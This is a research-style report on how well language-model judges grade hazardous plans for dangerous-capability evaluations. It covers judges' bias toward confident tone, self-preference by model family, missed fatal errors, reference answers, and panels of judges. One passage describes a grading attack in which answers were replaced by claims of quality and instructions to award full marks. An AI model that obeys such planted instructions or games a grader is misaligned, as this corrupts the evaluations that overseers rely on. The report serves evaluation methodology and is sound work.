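In the most thorough recent test of tone, Macharla Vasu and colleagues took 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each. They told it to preserve the length, structure and scientific content. Six judges then reviewed every version separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a score above 4.5 as acceptance.

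| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Mean scores (confident, hedged) | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
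| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six judges preferred the confident version, which won between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the hedged one. The average gain was only about 0.1 to 0.8 points, no more than the typical variation when the same judge reviews the same paper repeatedly. That variation ranged from about 0.5 points for four of the judges to 1.2 for Gemini, so much of Gemini's switching in both directions is probably noise.

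A small gain can change a decision when scores are near the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions only 0.4 points more on average, but its scores clustered around the acceptance threshold, and 21% of the papers passed only when they sounded confident. Qwen's gain was nearly as large but almost never changed a decision, because its scores were far above the threshold. A confident tone could likewise change whether a hazardous plan is judged feasible if its score is near the feasibility threshold.

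The effect of tone is mostly a penalty for hedging and only partly a reward for confidence. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the hedged versions were much further from normal writing. All six judges scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. In a further test with three judges, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores every time, while adding assertive words to the hedged versions did not reliably raise them.

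Hedging may also change the content a little. "The method improves accuracy" and "the method may improve accuracy" are different claims, and the hedged versions scored lower (0.895) than the confident ones (0.965) on an automated check of factual consistency. Removing the hedges raised the score to 0.935. A careful human reviewer might also have marked down a paper with hedges in every paragraph. Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't have people review the rewritten papers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the judges were more sensitive to tone than experts are.

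A judge can agree well with human reviewers and still favour confident writing. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human reviewers slightly better than they matched one another, scoring 0.882 on the study's alignment measure against their 0.835. It also preferred the confident version by the largest ratio of any judge. The judges' written comments are little help in detecting the bias, because they changed with the scores. Reviews of the confident versions were more favourable about methodology, theory and contribution, so a reader checking the reasons for a score would have found reasons that seemed scientific.

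An earlier experiment, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), includes a comparison with people. It tested five models that graded short factual answers as right or wrong against a reference answer. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the answers. On correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. On correct answers from another system, it fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, dropped from 95.0% to 47.8% on GPT-4's answers, while GPT-4 Turbo improved slightly.

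Tone hardly affected the human graders, whose accuracy was 87.3% on both the plain answers and the versions with confident phrases, and 87.0% on the hedged versions. Confident phrases didn't help with the model judges either, and most of the models treated them slightly worse than plain statements. The bias evidently persisted in these older models even with a reference answer, which should have made tone irrelevant because the judge only had to compare two facts.

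In those cases, the judge marked a correct answer wrong because its author had expressed doubt. In a laboratory protocol, doubt can be correct and useful, such as a warning that a step often fails or that a quantity is only an estimate and needs a trial run. If the judge treats such warnings as a weakness, a protocol that includes them scores lower than one that leaves them out.

The experiment on research papers hints that judges penalize hedging even when it is justified. Cautious wording was presumably more appropriate for the rejected papers than for the accepted ones, yet all the judges but Gemini, five of the six, gave the rejected papers significantly higher scores when they sounded confident. Neither experiment matched the hedges to points that were uncertain, so the size of the penalty for a justified hedge is unknown. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that penalty would make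 a careful model look less capable than one that overstates its confidence.

### Claims of quality and authority

There is less evidence on whether a judge gives a plan extra credit for citing authorities or claiming to be reliable. Deng and colleagues tested the crudest form by replacing students' answers with text that contained no answer, including claims about quality and instructions to give full marks. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected more than 90% of these attempts. In some of the others, it treated the claims as a student's comments on their own work and gave partial credit. This was an easy test because there was no real content to weigh, and a plausible protocol that claims to follow a published method would be a harder test.

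Labels outside the text may also affect the score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges' reviews varied with the authors' affiliation, seniority and publication history. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested a change to the file name alone. It found a small average shift in the assessments, plus a second effect of comparable size that depended on the document. Effects that differ between documents partly cancel out in an average, so individual plans can have distorted scores even when an evaluator finds almost no overall bias.

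### Does a judge favour its own family?

AISI warns that judges can favour answers from models in their own family. The clearest sign of this on dangerous material comes from FUSE, where GPT-4o-mini is the main judge. On harm-test answers by GPT models, its scores were 7.9 points higher than the average of the five judges from other families. On answers by other models, the gap was only 1.4 to 2.6 points.

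The difference between these gaps, about 5 to 6.5 points out of 100, corresponds to the β3 term in the statistical model and is separate from the judge's general leniency, which would affect every family equally. It is large enough to affect the ranking because the models' average harm scores are so close. GPT-5.4 ranks fifth for the severity of its answers. If the gap is the same for every GPT model, replacing GPT-4o-mini's scores with the other judges' average would move GPT-5.4 down to eighth or ninth.

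Self-preference is a plausible explanation, perhaps because models from one developer write in similar ways. But Jin and colleagues compare GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of other judges and don't break down the experts' scores by family, so GPT-4o-mini could be right about the GPT answers and the other judges too harsh. Their panel also can't show whether such favouritism is common, because GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the six judges from a family whose models took the harm test.

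SecRespond has a better design for this question because its three judges come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all have models in the test too. Wang and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the average of all three. The judges differed mainly in strictness, with the GPT judge the harshest, and none gave noticeably higher scores to its own family. But the average includes the judge's own score, which makes any favouritism look a third smaller than it is. If one judge scored its own family 0.3 points higher than the other two did, its score would be only 0.2 points above the average.

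The two results may differ because SecRespond's checklist leaves less room for taste than FUSE's scale for how actionable an answer is. SecRespond's judges are also much stronger, but that may not explain the difference. Soumik cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which self-preference was not strongly correlated with a judge's capability. In Soumik's own comparison of answers by Gemini and Claude, the judges didn't consistently prefer answers from their own model family.

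### Detailed, fluent and wrong

Little of this evidence comes from hazardous plans, and none of the length, formatting, tone or authority experiments above used them. SecRespond is defensive work. FUSE's family comparison is the closest, but most of its questions concern everyday laboratory practice. It is reasonable to expect some bias on hazardous plans, since the effects appear in several kinds of text and several model families, but nobody can apply an effect size from a conference paper to an attack plan.

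A bias toward length and confidence would most distort the scores of plans that are fluent, detailed and wrong. When a long, confident plan is correct, a biased judge still gives it the high score it deserves, though partly for the wrong reasons. The bias changes the verdict only when a plan's appearance doesn't match its correctness. A fatal error doesn't make a plan shorter, less organised or less assured. As author models improve, their failed plans also look more like successful ones, so style becomes a less useful clue to quality.

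*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows that relying on appearances can make a judge much less accurate. The judges chose between two answers to a question about an image, and often favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% on the original data, where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly better than guessing.

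Such averages can hide how strongly a judge favors the more informative answer. A judge with 65% accuracy on the first mix and 52% on the second must be right about 88% of the time when the more informative answer is correct, but only about 16% of the time when that answer is wrong. The judges in the study could have found the error by looking at the image. A judge of a hazardous plan needs to know enough science to find the error, and without that knowledge it may have only the level of detail to go on.

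The same weakness could distort a comparison between groups of people. In an uplift study, volunteers with a language model will probably write longer and more polished plans than volunteers with only a search engine. If both groups' plans fail for the same technical reason, experts who spot the error would find no uplift, but a judge that misses it and gives polished writing higher scores would wrongly show uplift.

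## Can a judge notice an error that goes beyond its own knowledge?

A judge often can't notice such an error unless someone supplies the missing knowledge. On questions that a judge could not have answered itself, its verdicts have agreed with experts' only slightly better than chance, and giving it a correct reference answer restored most of the lost agreement. But nobody has a complete reference answer for an attack plan that takes an unfamiliar route. The experiments that measure this all use harmless material, including finance questions, legal judgments and ordinary laboratory protocols, so evaluators can't assume that the same detection rates hold for hazardous plans.

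### Is checking easier than writing?

Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute. If plans are also easier to check than to write, a judge doesn't have to be as capable as the author model. The author has to get every essential step right, so a judge can reject the plan after finding one fatal error. The judge can also use knowledge from the experts who wrote the rubric or the reference answer.

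However, a protocol, unlike a finished sudoku, doesn't contain everything a reader needs to check it. A step with the wrong temperature reads just as well as one with the right temperature. Also, finding one error is only enough to reject a plan. To pass one, a judge has to be right about every step.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an everyday example of an error that nobody could detect from an AI system's reply alone. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

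The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, measured the effect of giving judges the source documents, using a public collection of claims labelled as supported or unsupported. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Supplying the documents made far more difference than changing the judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

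In those tests, someone could give the judge a document that showed what was correct. Whether a hazardous plan is correct depends on how cells, chemicals or computer networks behave, and the judge has only its training and whatever the experts wrote down.

Experts can't list every possible error in a rubric. A protocol with 20 steps, each with a material, an amount, a temperature and a duration, has 80 entries that could be wrong, before counting steps in the wrong order or unstated assumptions. A rubric can list the required steps and the most likely mistakes, but an unusual plan can fail in a way that the rubric's writers never considered. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biology research tasks, argues that published studies also have unexpected flaws that no checklist can specify in advance. One of its tests therefore asks models to work out, without a checklist,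 why experts excluded a study from a review.

A longer checklist may not help if the judge and the author model learned the same false information. The judge will then treat the wrong step as correct, because it matches what the judge would have written itself.

### Grading questions that the judge got wrong

The most direct test of this worry compares a judge's grading on questions it can answer with its grading on questions it can't. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used 160 questions that financial professionals wrote with worked solutions, plus 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Human graders marked each answer three times, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

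Five of the six models then served as judges and labelled each answer correct or incorrect. Because the judges had also taken the test, Krumdick and colleagues knew which questions each could answer. They gave the judge no reference, its own answer as a reference, or a reference written by a person. The table shows the kappa between each judge and the human graders.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer | Could not answer: human reference |
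|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge had a kappa above 0.18 on the questions it couldn't answer. The human reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same answers, so the mix of correct and incorrect answers can't be the main reason for the low kappas. It could still be part of the reason, because most other models probably get those questions wrong too, and kappa falls when nearly all the answers are wrong. A second version of the test removed this imbalance by having the judge choose between one correct and one incorrect answer. In that version, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions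 it could answer and 0.30 on the rest.

A small judge with a human reference did better than a large judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B, which can run on a good home computer, had a kappa of 0.54 to 0.56 when given the reference, while GPT-4o had at most 0.46 without it.

The judge's own answer was a poor substitute, although *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper behind the older benchmark, had recommended it. Because judges were bad at grading mathematics and reasoning, the paper proposed having the judge solve the problem first and then use its solution as the reference. This can keep a judge from being misled by a wrong answer to a question it knows how to solve. On questions it can't solve, the method gives the judge a wrong answer to compare against, and GPT-4o's kappa in the paired test fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference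 answers that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent.

The judges also passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference answer or only one they had written. A preference for familiar wording could explain this, but so could a misconception that led the same model both to write the wrong answer and to accept it.

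Other studies support the general finding. In JudgeBench, an earlier benchmark by Tan and colleagues, judges choose between responses that differ in correctness, and Krumdick and colleagues describe the judges' performance on it as poor. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested in three languages both what judges knew about a task and how they graded it. As their title suggests, judges who make mistakes tend to grade too generously.

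### What a reference answer can and can't supply

A reference doesn't have to come from a person, but it has to be correct, because even a slightly wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Averaged over the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong.

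A judge with a good reference can become strict instead of lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about written laws, the judge had the official answer to each question. It wrongly passed 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly failed 10.8%. Since 28% of the answers were incorrect, it passed about 3% of the incorrect answers and failed 15% of the correct ones. Some of the correct answers it failed were less specific than the official answer. A judge could fail a workable plan that leaves out detail for the same reason.

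Judges don't always follow the reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct reference answers for different ones and told judges to grade by the reference, but the judges often followed their own beliefs instead. Krumdick and colleagues also saw a judge overrule a deliberately wrong reference that it considered mistaken. Overruling a false reference keeps the error out of the score, but a judge can't always tell a false reference from a true one that contradicts its beliefs. An expert's notes may record practical experience that contradicts the textbooks, and the judge could reject the notes on the points where it most needs them.

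References work best when there is only one right answer. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on single-answer questions but not on news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable. A judge given only a correct reference summary did no better than one given nothing (0.552 against 0.565). Adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, apparently because the judge flagged harmless differences.

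A protocol is more like a summary than a quiz question because there are usually several sound ways to reach the same goal. This is a reason to give the judge a list of requirements instead of one model solution. In a comparable test by Kumar and colleagues, telling the judge what requirements the output had to meet reduced false complaints the most, but all of the improvement in finding errors came from the source material. If the same holds for hazardous plans, a list of requirements will make a judge fairer without making it much better at spotting errors that the list doesn't mention.

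### Errors planted in laboratory protocols

Another way to test a judge is to change one detail in a correct protocol and see whether the model flags the error. This gives two figures that an average score doesn't show. The detection rate is the share of flawed protocols the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound protocols it flags.

*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) did this with ordinary biology protocols from published collections. A language model made small changes, such as altering a number, and biologists with doctorates reviewed every item in the test set. About half of the roughly 1,000 test items contained an error. Ten models classified each item as correct or incorrect, first directly and then after writing out their reasoning. The paper reports precision, but its figures imply the false-alarm rates below.

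| Model | Errors flagged | False alarms | Errors flagged after reasoning | False alarms after reasoning | Stated reason matched the real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 4% | 29% | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 12% | 53% | 25% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 22% | 59% | 22% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 54% | 28% | 89% | 61% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 40% | 84% | 57% | 45% |

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ mostly in how readily they flag a protocol as flawed. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest detection rate in the direct test, but it isn't clearly the best at telling flawed protocols from sound ones. Its detection rate is 26 points higher than its false-alarm rate, compared with 25 points for GPT-4o, which caught far fewer errors, and 30 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

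Reasoning had much the same effect. QwQ-32B's detection rate rose from 54% to 89%, but its false-alarm rate rose almost as much, and its stated reason matched the real error only 23% of the time. It was mostly reporting errors more often, whether or not they existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate rose less, but its false-alarm rate did not rise, so it did get better at telling whether there was an error.

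The last column is therefore the most informative. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) studies judges that check documents against an incomplete record. It scores each finding by the reason given, because a judge can easily flag the right item for the wrong reason. An evaluator who sees only a low score for a flawed plan can't tell whether the judge found the fatal error or disliked something harmless.

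Liu and colleagues also used a judge to decide whether a model's stated reason matched the real error. In a blind check of 200 samples, this judge agreed with human experts 94% of the time. The judge was given the error, so it only had to compare two descriptions, which is much easier than finding a scientific error unaided.

Judges may be somewhat better at noticing errors than these figures suggest. Small changes to a number aren't always fatal, and even an expert might miss some of them without the original for comparison. The test also includes no human detection rate. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and a model released in late 2026 would very probably do better.

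Laurent and colleagues set a stricter standard for errors by having biology experts alter 125 protocols so that each would unambiguously fail. The model is given a description of a failed experiment and has to name the one error that caused the failure. This is easier than a judge's job in one respect, because the model is told from the start that something went wrong. The test can't measure false alarms, since every protocol contains an error. The task is still hard for fairly recent models, including ones from the GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 generation. Across the benchmark's main groups of tasks, accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on its 2024 predecessor, partly because the new version has no multiple-choice options.

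BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) also tests error identification, using biology protocols. FindTheFlaws (Recchia et al., 2025) does so with five datasets from different expert fields, which contain long verified solutions and flawed ones in which annotators have marked the reasoning errors. These errors are closer than an altered number to what a judge meets in practice, because they can occur in an argument that looks sound from one line to the next.

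### A judge that overlooked what the examiners found

Planted errors are isolated, but a weak plan can have a dozen problems at once. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge can overlook many serious faults together. The researchers entered three models in the qualifying exam for members of the Polish body that rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a legal judgment on an invented case. The official examiners graded the three drafts, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria from the examiners' own documents.

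| Author model | Use of legal provisions, out of 30 (examiners, judge) | Analysis of the facts, out of 30 (examiners, judge) | Total, out of 100 (examiners, judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0, 28 | 5, 27 | 37, 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0, 28 | 8, 27 | 30, 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0, 28 | 4, 25 | 8, 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three drafts and the judge passed them all. The judge's offset was about 63 points, far larger than any on biological or chemical plans. On legal provisions, the examiners gave all three drafts zero and the judge gave them nearly full marks. The examiners found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist, that GPT-4.1 had misidentified the legal issue, and that Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding, an error that a reader could notice without legal training.

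The judge and the examiners nearly agreed about language. The judge gave both GPT-4.1 and Claude 8 points out of 10, and the examiners gave them 7. Karp and colleagues say that the drafts looked legally valid at first glance, even to the examiners, who changed their minds on a closer reading. The judge seems to have graded the drafts on that first impression.

This result can't be explained by the judge being weaker than the models that wrote the drafts. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were newer than the judge, GPT-4o, but Bielik is a small Polish model with 11 billion parameters. The judge scored Bielik's draft only 3 points below GPT-4.1's, while the examiners' scores for the two drafts differed by 29 points.

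Karp and colleagues say that they also gave the judge the correct legal analysis, although their step-by-step description of the grading software mentions only the criteria, the instructions and the draft. If the judge had the analysis, the case is striking evidence that a reference can fail. If it didn't, the result is what one would expect from the finance experiment. The study covers three drafts, one judge and one prompt, so it can show that such a failure happens but not how often. The examiners' comments also seem to conflict on one point, since they faulted Claude for a panel of one member and GPT-4.1 for a panel of several in the same case.

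A judge sometimes notices an error but doesn't treat it as fatal. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that omitted the provision that decided the case. Three judges, including GPT-5.4 Pro, noticed the omission. One called the provision decisive but still placed the answer in the tier for acceptable reasoning. The judges gave the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. One human examiner gave it 1 because of the omission, but the other two gave it 7 and 8, so the judges' scores were well within the human range. A judge can have all the knowledge it needs and still misjudge how much an error matters, and experts may disagree about that too.

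Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) also found that a judge often disagreed with specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, they had GPT-4 evaluate answers about diet and mental health. The specialists agreed with GPT-4 on which answer was better overall 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Krumdick and colleagues describe this agreement as only moderate. The study used just 25 questions, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

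### What missed errors do to a set of plans

A judge can catch most fatal errors and still pass more flawed plans than sound ones. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are sound and the other 80 each contain a fatal error. A judge that passes 95% of the sound plans and catches 60% of the fatal errors would pass 19 sound plans and 32 flawed ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 19 | 1 | 20 |
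| Plans with a fatal error | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| All plans | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The judge passes 51 plans, and only 19 of them (37%) are sound. An evaluator who trusts its verdicts would report that half of the author model's plans are likely to work, when the true figure is a fifth. The judge's failing grades are much more reliable. Of the 49 plans it fails, 48 contain a fatal error.

In general, if s is the share of plans that are sound, p the share of sound plans that the judge passes, and d the share of fatal errors that it catches, then

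share of passed plans that are sound = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − d))

Flawed plans outnumber sound ones by four to one, so most of the plans the judge passes are flawed. For 90% of the passed plans to be sound, the judge could pass only two of the 80 flawed plans, so it would have to catch more than 97% of fatal errors. If only 5 of the 100 plans were sound, the original judge would pass about 43 plans, and only 11% of them would be sound.

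The judge in the example is also better than the models in BioProBench's direct test. With GPT-4o's rates from that test, 67 of the 100 plans would pass, and 26% of those would be sound. With DeepSeek-R1's rates, only 39 plans would pass, but still just 31% of those would be sound, and 8 of the 20 sound plans would be rejected. If plans were picked at random, 20% would be sound.

Wrongly passed plans make a harmless model look dangerous, even if they may seem like a safe kind of mistake to an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid missing a danger. They can also hide progress. If a new model doubles the number of sound plans from 20 to 40 out of 100, the same judge would report only a modest rise, from 51% to 62%.

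### When judges make the same mistakes

Using several judges would help a lot if they missed different errors. Suppose three judges like the one in the example grade every plan independently, and a plan fails if any of them objects. All three would miss an error only 6% of the time (0.4³), so about 5 flawed plans would pass instead of 32. About 17 sound plans would pass, so 77% of the passed plans would be sound. If the three judges always made the same mistakes, the second and third would add nothing, and only 37% of the passed plans would be sound, the same as with one judge.

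Real judges seem close to the second case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language-model judges with a cheaper judge it calls a decision model. On health conversations, the decision model made 92 errors, and three language models, including one from the Gemini family and one from DeepSeek, gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 27.5%.

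Confidence didn't help separate good verdicts from bad ones. On 84 errors that the decision model made with high confidence, across several datasets, the median of the three language models repeated the wrong answer 82 times, gave the right answer once, and gave a different wrong answer once.

The study counts a verdict as wrong when it differs from the human label, so some of these shared errors may not be real errors. When four different judges all reject a label, the label may be wrong. Some cases may also be so ambiguous that any careful reader could reach the opposite verdict. Excluding such cases would reduce the overlap, but it is hard to say by how much unless experts review the disputed cases again.

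The study measures judges that repeat one another's mistakes. A judge that approves the author model's mistake is a slightly different problem with a similar cause. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can all pick up the same popular misconception or the same wrong value from an old, widely copied protocol.

### Would a stronger judge close the gap?

More capable models find more errors. In BioProBench's direct test, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 12 points for GPT-4 Turbo (2023) and by 30 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). If the judge in the 100-plan example caught 80% of fatal errors instead of 60%, it would pass 35 plans, and 54% of those would be sound.

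But author models improve as well, and their flawed plans become harder to catch even if the errors are no subtler, because each plan contains fewer of them. A judge that has a 60% chance of noticing any one fatal error will catch about 94% of plans that contain three, because it needs to notice only one. If a better author model makes just one fatal error per flawed plan, the same judge catches only 60% of those plans. The rate drops further if the remaining errors are also the ones that models find hardest to recognise.

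The judge's knowledge therefore matters relative to the author's. Evaluators usually test the newest model, so there may be no judge that is clearly ahead of it. FUSE's small judge was well behind many of the models it graded, while BioTAQ's judges were far ahead of theirs, so neither study shows what happens when the two are equal. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows mathematically that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of expert labels an evaluator needs by more than half.

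Better author models do help in one way, because as more of their plans become sound, a larger share of the passed plans will be sound even if the judge stays the same. With 50 sound plans out of 100, the judge from the example would pass about 68, and 70% of those would be sound. The judge's passes are therefore least reliable when sound plans are rare, which is when an evaluator is trying to establish whether a model has become dangerous at all.

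### Search tools and debate

A judge should do better if it can look up what it doesn't know. AISI's grader for long-form tasks could not check facts. Liu and colleagues built a system that searches their collection of 27,000 protocols before it answers. Its F1 on planted errors was 82%, compared with 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

That gain probably overstates how much search would help with an unfamiliar plan. The test protocols came from the same sources as the searchable collection, so the system could often find a closely related text to compare with the protocol. On 108 protocol questions from another benchmark, search raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%, or about four more correct answers. A plan that takes a new route is more like those questions than like the test protocols.

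The wrong document can also lead a judge to make more false complaints. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the real source with a plausible but incorrect document, the judge's false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A model that finds the right text must still apply it correctly. In the Polish exam, all three author models could search laws and earlier rulings, but none earned points for its use of legal provisions. Evaluators may also not want a judge to send the contents of a hazardous plan to a public search engine.

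Another approach is debate, in which one model argues that a plan would work, another argues that it would fail, and the judge decides who is right. The judge only has to recognise an error when the opponent points it out, rather than find it alone. The 94% agreement in BioProBench shows how much easier grading becomes when the judge knows where the error is, but that judge also knew the error was real. In a debate, the opponent also has to attack sound plans and may invent convincing faults in them, so a judge without the relevant knowledge could fail plans that would have worked.

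Debate also depends on at least one of the models being able to recognize the error. If all of them have learned the same wrong value, the opponent will criticize something else. Using debaters from different companies should make this less likely, but the judges that repeated one another's errors on health conversations also came from different companies. None of the planted-error tests described above included a debate, so there is no detection rate to compare with the other methods. A useful trial would run debates on both flawed and sound protocols, and count an error as found only when the opponent identifies it.

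## How can a judge's scores be checked and corrected?

Evaluators can correct a judge's pass rate or average score if experts have graded enough plans of the same kind. They can't correct its verdict on a single plan unless an expert reads that plan. A correction that works for plans written by one model can be badly wrong for plans written by another.

### Ranking models or finding a dangerous one

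An evaluator who only wants to rank models needs only rank agreement. An offset in the judge's scores does not change the ranking if it is the same for every author model, and random errors on individual plans mostly cancel out over a few hundred plans.

An evaluator deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs absolute agreement only near that threshold. If plans pass at 50, scoring a plan 25 instead of 10 doesn't change the result, but scoring it 55 instead of 45 turns a failure into a pass. Good average agreement across the whole scale is therefore weak evidence of accuracy around 50.

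A generous judge causes false alarms, which may lead the developer to delay a release for no reason or add safeguards that hinder legitimate researchers. A strict judge misses danger, which is usually the worse mistake. An evaluator may therefore reasonably prefer a generous judge, as long as experts check the plans it passes.

When an evaluator only wants to know whether a model can write any workable plan, the judge's task is easier because it needs to rank just one such plan near the top. Experts read from the top and can stop at the first plan they confirm.

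### Repeated grading and panels of judges

Averaging several runs of the judge reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent error. Suppose a judge overrates a plan by 20 points on average, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6. The average of nine runs has a standard deviation of only 2, but it is still about 20 points too high. Repeated runs also show which plans the judge passes in some runs and fails in others, and those are good candidates for an expert to read.

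A panel of different judges can also offset errors peculiar to one judge, but not errors they all share. The effect depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) graded answers to Swiss law-exam questions with three judges and kept the lowest score for each answer. This reduces overly generous grading and limits judges' favouritism towards models from their own family, because any lower score from another judge replaces the inflated one. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same rule would reduce false alarms but miss more workable plans, since one wrongly strict judge is enough to fail a plan. Keeping the highest score would have the opposite effect.

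A majority vote can hide how often judges disagree. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch meant to restore safe behaviour to open models that others have retrained. Three small judges, with about 27, 8 and 4 billion parameters, labelled the responses, for example as refusing or complying. The vote produced a label for more than 99.99% of 275,966 items, but all three judges agreed on only 22.4% of them, which is less often than three tossed coins would all match (25%).

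The choice of judge changed the study's result. On eight retrained versions of a small Llama model, the patch raised the safety score by 8.5 points when responses were scored by majority vote of the three judges. With the largest judge alone, the score rose by 12.1 points, and with either of the other two alone, it fell by 0.1. The single-judge figures leave out two of the eight models. When Han and Takahashi counted a response as safe if any of the three judges did, the gain was 26.6 points.

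A fourth judge checked a sample of the cyber responses and agreed with the panel on only 39% of the 28 items where the panel had been unanimous, so unanimous labels were not clearly more reliable. No humans labelled the responses, so we can't tell which judges were right. The labels also concern compliance, so they don't show how a panel would divide over whether a plan works. But the study is a good reason to publish the vote split along with the majority label, and to send divided cases to experts.

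### Which plans should experts read?

Experts can remove the judge's false alarms by reading every plan it passes. In the earlier example of 100 plans, they would read 51 and reject the 32 with fatal errors. This would roughly halve their workload, and the only mistake left would be the one sound plan that the judge failed.

The evaluator can catch some wrongly failed plans by having experts also read those just below the threshold. The larger the judge's errors on individual plans, the further below the threshold experts need to read. In FUSE, the judge's harm score for a single answer could be off by about 32 points even after subtracting its average offset. A band extending 32 points on either side of a threshold of 50 would cover nearly two thirds of the scale, so experts might have to read most of the answers.

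A strict judge can also give a workable plan a score far below the threshold, usually because the plan uses a method the rubric doesn't mention. Finding out how often this happens requires experts to read a random sample of the plans the judge failed, and the sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the test has 1,000 plans instead of 100, with the same proportions, so the judge fails 490 plans, 10 of which are sound. Experts who read 50 of the 490 have about a one-in-three chance of finding no sound plan. If they find none, as many as 27 could still be among the 490.

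This sample matters most when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that look for mistakes by AI agents handling transactions, includes a batch in which this happened. No formula can recover the true number of mistakes from a count of zero, since the count would be the same whether there were no mistakes or the judge had missed them all. The evaluator has the same problem when a judge gives every hazardous plan a failing grade.

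### Correcting the pass rate

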